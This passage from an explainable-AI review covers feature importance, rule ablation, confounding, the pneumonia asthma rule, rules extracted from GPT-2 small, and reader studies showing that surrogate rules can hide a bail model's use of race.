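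If breaking a rule does not change the prediction, the rule may still describe the model correctly. In a model that predicts yes if A or B holds, the rule "if A, yes" is true without exception. But when a case has both A and B, removing A leaves the prediction at yes. Breaking a rule tests whether its conditions were needed in a particular case, whereas an abductive explanation shows that they were enough.

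Rule-breaking is a better test than rule ablation of whether surrogate rules describe the underlying model, because it runs that model. However, it requires changing a case, and some changes produce cases that could never exist.

### Inputs that cannot occur

If an analyst raises a vessel's minimum speed from 1 to 5 km/h but leaves its median speed at 2 km/h, the resulting record is impossible. The forest will still classify it, using rules learned without any such examples.

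Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how such inputs can mislead. They generated ten features with values between 0 and 1, and this outcome:

*y* = *x*1 + *x*2 + *x*3 + *x*4 + *x*5 + 0*x*6 + 0.5*x*7 + 0.8*x*8 + 1.2*x*9 + 1.5*x*10 + noise.

Hooker and Mentch trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases at a time and measured permutation importance. When all the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in the right order. They then gave *x*1 and *x*2 a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks ranked these two above *x*3, *x*4 and *x*5, although all five have the same weight, and often above *x*9, which has a larger weight. The linear models kept the right order.

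In a variant where *x*1 and *x*2 had a weight of 0.8, the overstatement disappeared in larger samples when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, it shrank but was still present at 5,000 cases.

A simpler simulation explains the forests' behaviour. The outcome depended only on *x*1, but *x*2 had a correlation of 0.9 with *x*1, so the two features were usually both low or both high in the training cases. Shuffling *x*2 creates cases far from these, with a high *x*1 and a low *x*2. Some trees send such a case to a leaf with training cases where both features were high, and others to a leaf where both were low. The trees' average prediction therefore moves towards the middle, although *x*2 does not affect the outcome.

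A tree may contain the rule "if *x*2 is below 0.2, predict a low value". This works for the training cases because a low *x*2 almost always comes with a low *x*1. The rule has no condition on *x*1, so it also applies to the artificial cases, where it is wrong.

Whether this is an error depends on the question. The forest does respond to *x*2 in such cases, so an analyst who wants to know how it behaves on them gets a correct answer. It is a mistake to use the average over mostly impossible cases to measure how the forest behaves on real ones. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

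Sometimes the problem is visible in the results. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear model with interactions to data on house prices in Boston. Shuffling one feature, a measure of land zoning, raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only about 84, so the model became much worse than guessing the average price every time. When they calculated SHAP values for a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), one of the predictions used in the calculation was about −1,000.

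The random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected. A tree predicts averages of training outcomes, so it can't return a price outside the range it was trained on. Limited outputs also have a drawback for someone auditing rules. A rule-based classifier always returns one of its ordinary classes, even for an impossible input, so the analyst sees no absurd output that would reveal the problem.

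Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues propose checks for studies that scramble inputs in order of importance in *BASED-XAI* (2022). They train another model on shuffled labels, so it learns nothing useful, and treat its performance as a floor. If scrambling lowers the real model's performance below that floor, unrealistic cases are probably part of the reason. They also add four random features to the data and advise against drawing conclusions about any real feature that ranks below the highest-ranked of these.

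Hameed and colleagues' advice on categories applies directly to rules. Many programs turn a feature such as housing type into several yes-or-no columns, one for each type. If the analyst changes only one column, an applicant may end up with two types of housing or none. Their method changes the whole category at once, so the result is always valid.

### Replacing a value with a plausible one

Conditional methods, such as the shuffling that Strobl and colleagues proposed, avoid most unrealistic cases by choosing a replacement that fits the other features.

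Hooker and Mentch tried a conditional method on their ten features, along with three methods that train a new model after dropping, shuffling or conditionally replacing the feature. All four ranked the features in roughly the same order, and all four gave *x*1 and *x*2 less importance when the two were correlated. For a linear model, they showed that the conditional score per case is

2 × weight² × (variance of the feature that the other features do not explain).

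When *x*1 is independent of the others, its variance is 1/12, so its score is 1/6, or 0.167. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the score drops to 0.033 when *x*1 has a correlation of 0.9 with *x*2. This is lower than the score of about 0.04 for *x*7, which has half the weight. But raising *x*1 by one unit still raises the outcome by one unit. Like refitting, the conditional score measures what *x*1 adds to the other features, not the size of its effect.

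Direct changes and conditional methods differ most clearly when one feature is a copy of another. Suppose a forest predicts by majority vote, and 60 trees follow A while 40 follow an exact copy of A. Changing only A reverses every prediction, and changing only the copy reverses none. A conditional method gives zero for both, because the value of each feature fixes the value of the other. The direct change correctly shows that the forest follows A, even though A could never actually differ from its copy. The conditional result is also correct, since A adds no information to its copy.

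Conditional methods also need a model of how the features depend on one another, and different models can produce very different results. Borgonovo and colleagues predict each feature from the others, shuffle the part the prediction doesn't explain, and use ranks to keep the new values within the observed range. On the Boston data, this reduced the zoning feature's score from about 220 to 0.72. A second restricted method, which generates artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, reduced it only to 54.

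Recent guides to feature importance start with the question the analyst wants to answer. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* warns that a feature can have high permutation importance without any association with the outcome. In its example, *x*1 and *x*2 are identical, neither is related to the outcome, and the model predicts *x*1 − *x*2, which is always zero. Shuffling *x*1 raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3. A nonzero conditional score does mean that the feature carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. The guide also cites a study in which practitioners chose between explanation methods largely on superficial grounds, such as publication year or agreement with their intuition.

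The table gives the meaning of a rise in prediction error under each procedure, ignoring sampling error.

| What the analyst changes | What a rise in error means |
|---|---|
| The model, by deleting *F*'s rules | The remaining rules and the default class do worse without the deleted rules |
| *F* alone, by shuffling | This model responds to *F*, perhaps only in cases that cannot occur |
| *F*, to values that fit the other features | This model uses *F*, and *F* adds information about the outcome |
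| The training data, by leaving out *F* and refitting | The learning program predicts better with *F* than without it |

The guides disagree most about how to treat information that several features share. *Disentangled Feature Importance* argues that each of several correlated features can deserve credit. For example, genes in the same biological pathway may all carry the signal that a model uses, and a conditional score would treat each as redundant. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to describe the pathway, but less so if a laboratory wants to know which gene it can stop measuring. *Null importance* (2026) accordingly classifies methods by the kind of irrelevance that a score of zero would indicate, and by the assumptions needed to read the score that way, rather than offering a single definition of relevance.

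The procedures in the table change nothing outside the model and its data. *xplainfi* distinguishes a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning program, and to the process that generated the data. It also notes that importance does not imply a causal effect.

### Confounding

In the three-rule example, 79 per cent of applicants with high savings repay, but only 31 per cent of those with low savings do. The 48-point difference arises entirely because a steady job leads to both savings and repayment. A common cause like this is called a confounder. If a charity gave savings to people without a steady job, the lender's model would start to grant them loans, but they would be no more likely to repay.

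An analyst who knew about the job could correct for it. The usual formula, back-door adjustment, averages over the confounder *C*:

*P*(*Y* | do(*F* = *a*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *F* = *a*, *C* = *c*) × *P*(*C* = *c*), where the sum is over all values *c* of *C*.

The repayment rate is 85 per cent among people with a steady job and 25 per cent among the others, whether their savings are high or low. The formula therefore gives 55 per cent for both levels of savings, so the effect is zero, as it should be.

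In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2021) point out that the partial dependence plot, a common way to show a model's behaviour, uses the same formula. The plot sets a feature to one value in every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. If the model predicts the average outcome correctly and its other features include the right confounders, the plot shows the feature's causal effect. They say this requires a model that predicts well, knowledge of the subject in the form of a causal diagram, and a suitable way to display the model's behaviour.

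The diagram is the hardest to supply, because the data alone do not determine it. The other features must account for the common causes of *F* and the outcome, and they must not include consequences of *F*. If a higher income lets people build savings, and savings help them repay, a model that holds savings fixed leaves out part of income's effect. Deleting rules does not help with either problem, since the remaining rules still describe the same records.

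The time feature in the Covid-19 forest, Days_passed, has no causal effect of its own on infections. It stands in for other things that changed over time, such as the weather, virus variants, restrictions and behaviour. If an analyst changes Days_passed from October to May and the predicted incidence level changes, this shows that the forest uses the date, but not that the date causes infections.

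The 784 rules left after deleting time combine cases from different periods, so confounding by time may be worse among them than among rules that apply to the same period, where differences are at least not due to the season or national policy. Incidence can also affect mobility, because people and governments reduce travel when case numbers rise. So even if the mobility patterns in the remaining rules are sharper, they are no better as evidence that mobility caused infections, and they may be worse.

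### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a misleading rule comes from a 1990s project on predicting death from pneumonia, which was meant to help doctors decide which patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely recover at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used eight methods to build models from data on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. Over the range that mattered for the decision, the models' error rates were within 1 per cent of one another.

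*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-based model that had learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

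The rule correctly described the risk for patients with asthma under the usual care, but the doctors needed to know the risk if they sent the patient home. Intensive care was a consequence of asthma, not a common cause of asthma and survival, so it was not strictly a confounder. The rule might even have been correct about the overall effect of asthma in that hospital system. It was dangerous because using it to decide whom to send home would have changed the treatment.

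The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 on a common measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the networks had presumably learned the same pattern from the same data, and the team decided not to use them on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team could have corrected the asthma pattern, but worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see.

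In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a model that adds up separate contributions from single features and some pairs of features. This model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. This time, an expert could see asthma's contribution on its own and delete or redraw it in the trained model.

Leaving asthma out before training would have had a different result, because other features can take over its contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data give asthma a contribution of −4 percentage points to the risk of death and wheezing a contribution of +2. Asthma is present in 80 per cent of the patients who wheeze and in 5 per cent of the others. A model trained without asthma would then give wheezing a contribution of

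2 + (−4) × (0.80 − 0.05) = −1.

Wheezing now appears to protect patients, and the dangerous pattern has moved to a feature an auditor might not think to check. Deleting the asthma term after training leaves wheezing's contribution at +2.

Rule ablation also happens after training, but removing the asthma rules removes everything else in them too. An additive model keeps each feature's contribution separate, at least where no pair term involves asthma.

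Both kinds of deletion leave the model wrong about asthma, because it then treats patients with asthma like otherwise similar patients, although they would be at higher risk without intensive care. The expert has to add that knowledge from outside the data. The edited model may then look less accurate on past patients, because those with asthma did receive intensive care. A drop in test accuracy is therefore a poor reason to reject the edit.

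### Rules extracted from a neural network

The team could have stopped its rule-based model from using the asthma rule by deleting that rule, but deleting a surrogate rule about asthma would not have changed the neural network's predictions.

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to extract rules from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and their work shows how an intervention can help. GPT-2 small is a transformer, a neural network whose attention heads combine information from different parts of a text. The "features" in the title are signals inside the network, not input variables, and the researchers looked for rules that predict when a feature is active.

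There were three types of rule. A skip-gram rule makes a signal active when one word appears somewhere before another, such as "If" before "then". An absence rule keeps the signal inactive when a certain word is present. For example, one signal was usually active at the end of a web address, but not if the address contained "twitter". A counting rule depends on how often a word appears.

Friedman and colleagues found the rules by calculating two scores from the network's weights. One measures how strongly a later word draws the head's attention to an earlier one, and the other measures whether the earlier word raises or lowers the signal. They started with up to 10,000 word pairs for each signal and ranked them by importance. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the signals well. The approximation was generally worse in the higher layers, and the signals there needed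 more rules.

The test was fairly easy. The positive examples were the texts in which a signal was strongest, and the negative examples were random texts in which it was inactive. Few of the random texts would have closely resembled the positive ones, so a rule that was too broad could still score well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evaluation favours finding active cases over avoiding false alarms.

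Absence rules seem to be common, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for their share of the first layer's signals, with over a quarter in the abstract and over a third in the introduction. Both are rough estimates, because Friedman and colleagues checked only the highest-scoring pair of words for each signal.

The researchers then tested the absence rules by intervention. In ordinary text, a signal was weaker on average when its suppressing word was present, but texts with and without that word may differ in many other ways. So they took texts that activated a signal in the first layer, added the suppressing word to the beginning one to four times, and ran the network again. The signal weakened with each added copy. Some of the weakening could be due to the extra text, since any added word can draw attention away from the others. Adding an unrelated word to the same texts would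 show how much.

This experiment provides evidence about GPT-2 because it changed the text without changing the network. Deleting the absence rules from the extracted list would only have made the list a worse description of GPT-2. An analyst can check any surrogate rules by changing a feature in real cases and comparing how the rules and the network respond. High fidelity on unchanged cases is not enough, because rules can reproduce nearly all of a network's predictions while using different features from the network.

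## What reader studies show about missing features

A company that wants outsiders to accept its model can show them surrogate rules instead of the model. If race does not appear in those rules, readers may conclude that the model ignores it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model and several sets of surrogate rules to test this.

### A bail model and its surrogate rules

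The data describe about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record has 37 features and a label, which is "risky" if the defendant fled or committed another crime and "not risky" otherwise. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use. The students objected mainly to race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court.

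The researchers then built a classifier that uses race and gender but not the two features the students wanted. It classifies 83 per cent of the test cases correctly. It has one group of rules for African American defendants and another for everyone else. For example, it labels an African American man who doesn't pay rent as risky.

To explain this classifier, they adapted MUSE, a program that searches a pool of candidate rules for a small set of surrogate rules that agrees with the model. To keep race and gender out, they removed every candidate rule that used them, and they rewarded the program for including the features the students wanted. They made three sets of surrogate rules, with fidelities between 97.3 and 98.9 per cent. Two of the sets do not use race or gender.

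### Why fidelity does not identify a model's features

Lakkaraju and Bastani call surrogate rules "potentially misleading" if they have high fidelity and satisfy readers' wishes about which features to use, but the model does not satisfy those wishes. In their first theorem, they prove that such rules can have perfect fidelity. The proof uses two features that are always equal. The model tests the one that readers reject and the surrogate tests the other, so their predictions agree on every case.

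*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) contains a very similar example from real data, in which two rule lists identify poisonous mushrooms. One begins "if the odour is foul, poisonous" and has two more rules about odour. The other doesn't use odour and relies on features such as the colour of the veil and the spacing of the gills. According to the counts beside the rules, each list identifies 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and labels no edible ones as poisonous. The lists therefore have perfect fidelity to each other on these records, although odour rules decide two thirds of the poisonous cases in one and none in the other.

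The second theorem gives conditions under which misleading rules must exist. Call a model or a rule set acceptable if it uses the features readers want and omits those they reject. Then define three quantities:

- *L* is the share of cases on which the original model disagrees with its best surrogate, whatever features that surrogate uses.
- *ε*_R is the share on which the original model disagrees with the best acceptable model.
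- *ε*_A is the fidelity lost when the surrogate rules for that acceptable model must themselves be acceptable.

Some acceptable surrogate then disagrees with the original model on at most

*L* + 2*ε*_R + *ε*_A

of the cases. If *L* and *ε*_R are both 1 per cent and *ε*_A is 0.5 per cent, an acceptable surrogate with a fidelity of at least 96.5 per cent exists. Lakkaraju and Bastani expect *ε*_R to be small when a model can reconstruct the rejected features from the others, for instance race from a postcode. Lending rules that mention a neighbourhood but not race work in the same way.

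However, *ε*_R is also small if the rejected features hardly affect the original model's decisions. High fidelity without race could therefore mean that other features stand in for race, or that race seldom affects the model's decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani favour the first explanation, but they don't report how often changing a defendant's race or gender changes the classifier's decision, which would help to distinguish the two.

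Fidelity can also be high for a trivial reason. If a model labels 95 per cent of defendants as not risky, the rule "always predict not risky" has a fidelity of 95 per cent without using any features.

### The experiment with law students

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the classifier itself or one set of surrogate rules, assigned at random, along with its fidelity. They said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it, and why. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

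| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | included | omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate rules | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate rules | omitted | omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate rules | omitted | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the rules in the last row made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier. They don't give the group sizes, but the percentages suggest 1 student out of 11, 1 out of 10, 7 out of 10 and 8 out of 9. These groups add up to 40, one short of the reported total, so this reconstruction may be slightly off.

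The results support the main finding even though the groups are small. If the classifier and the rules in the last row had been equally convincing, a gap as large as 1 out of 11 against 8 out of 9 would occur only about once in a thousand experiments. The ratio of 9.8 is much less certain, because only one of the eleven students trusted the classifier. If one more had, the ratio would have been 4.9. The data also can't show whether including the features that students wanted increased trust, since the difference between 7 out of 10 and 8 out of 9 could easily be chance.

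The result may not apply to judges or to people who have thought less about the issue. The participants were 47 law students, only 16 of whom claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions. All 47 had told the researchers beforehand which features they objected to, which may have made them look for race and gender. The researchers inferred the importance of race from the pattern of answers and the students' reasons, without asking directly whether the model used it.

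The other six students could explore several explanations interactively, for instance by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but with six people the true rate of trust could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 64 per cent. The interactive explanations could also show race and gender, and in the main experiment the students distrusted the model whenever they saw those features. The small study can't show whether interaction helped in any way other than by revealing them.

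### Surrogate rules and the rules left after ablation

Every rule in the bail classifier comes under a condition on race, so rule ablation for race would delete them all and leave only the default class, "not risky". The model would then recommend releasing everybody. The surrogate rules without race do much better because a program searched for rules that agree with the classifier, whereas rule ablation only deletes rules.

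The second theorem therefore doesn't apply to rule ablation, because it guarantees only that good rules without the feature exist, not that the model already contains them. The first theorem's lesson still applies. When a feature has an exact copy, deleting its rules can leave every prediction unchanged, so unchanged predictions don't show that the full model ignored the feature.

The trust figures don't apply directly to ablation either. The rules left after an ablation are part of the model, while surrogate rules need not correspond to anything inside it. An analyst who has deleted the rules that use time also knows that the model contained them. Someone who sees only the remaining rules in a slide or report may not know this, and would then be in much the same position as the students who saw surrogate rules without race.

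### How people judge the rules they see

An ablation also changes which rules a reader has to judge. Fürnkranz and colleagues studied such judgments in five experiments, with 390 people recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Participants saw pairs of rules about mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities, and said which rule in each pair was more plausible. The researchers chose topics that people could understand but whose rules they could not check from memory.

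The participants tended to find longer rules more plausible for mushrooms and cities, although machine-learning researchers often assume that people prefer short rules. The rank correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities. For films and traffic accidents, participants showed no clear preference between short and long rules. Rule ablation tends to remove long rules, so on a subject like mushrooms the remaining rules might look less convincing regardless of the deleted feature's role.

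One explanation is that some readers misunderstand "and". In "she invited friends and colleagues", the word combines two groups, but in a rule it restricts the cases to those that meet both conditions. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, cite an experiment in which about a quarter of participants shaded a diagram as if "and" combined two groups. A reader who makes this mistake will think each extra condition makes a rule cover more cases. Kliegr and colleagues suggest using wording such as "and also" or drawing the rules as a tree.

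Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this explanation by adding screening questions that required participants to understand "and" in the logical sense. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened to 0.28 for mushrooms. But the new questions also raised the quiz's failure rate from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. The people who passed may have been more careful, so the experiment doesn't show that misreading "and" caused the preference.

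Readers can also give too little weight to the number of cases behind a rule. Kliegr and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which people must say whether a large or a small hospital has more days on which over 60 per cent of newborns are boys. The answer is the small one, because percentages vary more in small samples, but only 22 per cent of participants chose it. The proposed remedy is to present the number of cases as a count instead of a percentage.

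That remedy may not be enough. In their experiment on this question, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants both the counts for each rule (for example, that it matched 995 films and was right about 518 of them) and the percentage of correct predictions. Participants found rules more plausible when the percentage was higher, with a correlation of 0.24, but plausibility had no clear relation to the number of films. After an ablation, readers might therefore be too impressed by a remaining rule that is right about all five of its cases.

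In another experiment, people preferred rules with conditions that seemed relevant to the prediction, except when the rules were about traffic accidents. One highly relevant condition was often enough for them to prefer a rule. This matters for ablation because analysts usually delete a feature they think is important. The remaining rules may then look strange mainly because they lack the condition readers expect.

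### Other biases and proposed remedies

Kliegr and colleagues review 20 cognitive biases that could affect how people read rules. Five more seem relevant to rule ablation.

| Bias | Experiment and result | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing a probability with its inverse | Asked how likely a case was to belong to a class, about half of participants mostly gave the inverse probability | Clear wording; training in probability |
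| Context effect | Adding a dearer Panasonic oven to the options raised the cheaper Panasonic's share from 43% to 60% | Remove rules that look strong but are irrelevant |
| Reiteration effect | Repeated statements came to seem more valid, whether or not they were true | Prune or group overlapping rules |
| Confirmation bias | Instructions to consider both sides reduced one-sided arguments from 50% to 27.5% | Give such instructions; slow readers down |
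| Information bias | People thought a medical test worthwhile even when its result could not change the treatment | Show how important each condition is |

The first bias could affect anyone who reads feature usage. For the lender with 200 rules, a given feature appears on average in half of the refusing rules, but three quarters of the rules that use the feature refuse the loan. A reader who confuses these figures will misjudge how closely the feature is tied to refusals. Training may not help much. Kliegr and colleagues list it as a remedy but also cite a study that found it ineffective against this bias.

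The context effect suggests that a remaining rule could seem more convincing after an ablation only because the rules around it were removed. The proposed remedy also deletes rules, so it could cause the same kind of shift. Pruning overlapping rules to counter the reiteration effect has another drawback, since it changes the vote in a forest.

Analysts are especially prone to confirmation bias when they already have a view about the feature. An analyst who expects mobility to drive infections can easily find rules that fit, so it would be sensible to also look for rules that contradict this expectation.

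Kliegr and colleagues stress that these applications still need testing. Most of the experiments they review did not involve machine learning, and someone who chooses a microwave oven in a survey may not behave like an analyst who spends days with one rule set.

### Whether readers notice what is missing

More recent studies have tested whether people recognise the limits of an explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of either a decision tree or a logistic regression that predicted the risk of a disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, and only one of the two could be answered from the explanation.

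Participants did badly on the statements without an answer. They did best with counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to a case that would alter the prediction, but even then only 39 per cent recognised that they couldn't tell. Random guessing among three options would give 33 per cent. When the explanation was a diagram or formula of the model itself, people who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

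Participants who saw explanations of the decision tree recognised the limits less often than those who saw explanations of the logistic regression. This is relevant here because a tree is a set of rules in another form, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Some people may also avoid the "cannot infer" option because they assume a survey question has an answer.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked more closely at how such mistakes arise. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Seven of the nine assumed that the features named in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones for the original score. One also took a feature's absence from the explanation as evidence that its current value had helped the applicant, though the explanation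 showed neither this nor which features were most important.

Giving participants further explanations, first on one screen and then through a chatbot, often failed to correct their misunderstandings. Some ignored information that conflicted with their first reading. Xuan and colleagues then designed a chatbot that says when an explanation can't support a conclusion, explains why, and offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. A similar note on an ablated rule set could read: "These 784 rules do not use time. The full model has 3,313 other rules that do." Neither study used rule sets, so it is a reasonable guess that such a note would help.

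### Reading "if" as "because"

Readers can also mistake a rule for a causal claim. Someone who takes "if" to mean "because" might conclude from the pneumonia rule that asthma protects patients. The warning in the bail experiment addressed this kind of mistake, but students couldn't learn from it whether the model used race. Most of those who saw no mention of race still trusted the model.

Studies of rule explanations have so far provided only indirect evidence about how people understand "if". In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications, 12 participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that the rules lacked "reasoning". Those who complained seem to have noticed that a rule doesn't include its own justification. More worryingly, the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective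 on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong.

Experience with explanation methods may help readers relate a model's rules to its feature scores. *XALIGN* (2026) reports an expert evaluation of a tool that displays both. Participants who knew such methods found it easier to relate the two than a meteorology data expert who knew less about them. All the participants still found it hard to work out why the model had made a particular prediction.

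Many studies measure understanding by asking people to predict a model's output. In *Editable XAI* (2026), for example, 14 participants wrote and edited rules, then predicted what a model trained with those rules would do. Such tests can miss false beliefs about which features a model uses. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which used feature scores instead of rules, found that some participants who predicted a model's decisions accurately still described its decision rule incorrectly. Similarly, someone could use surrogate rules to predict a bail model's decisions well and still be wrong about whether it uses race.

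None of these studies showed readers a rule set before and after an ablation, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Experts assessed RuleSense, but nobody tested what they inferred from filtered rules.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run with three groups of readers. One group would see the full rule set, another would see only the rules left after the deletion, with a note about what was deleted, and the third would see those remaining rules without the note. Readers would then answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" when asked whether the full model uses the deleted feature, whether changing that feature would alter a particular prediction, and whether changing it in the world would alter the outcome. About 90 readers per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50 to 70 per cent.
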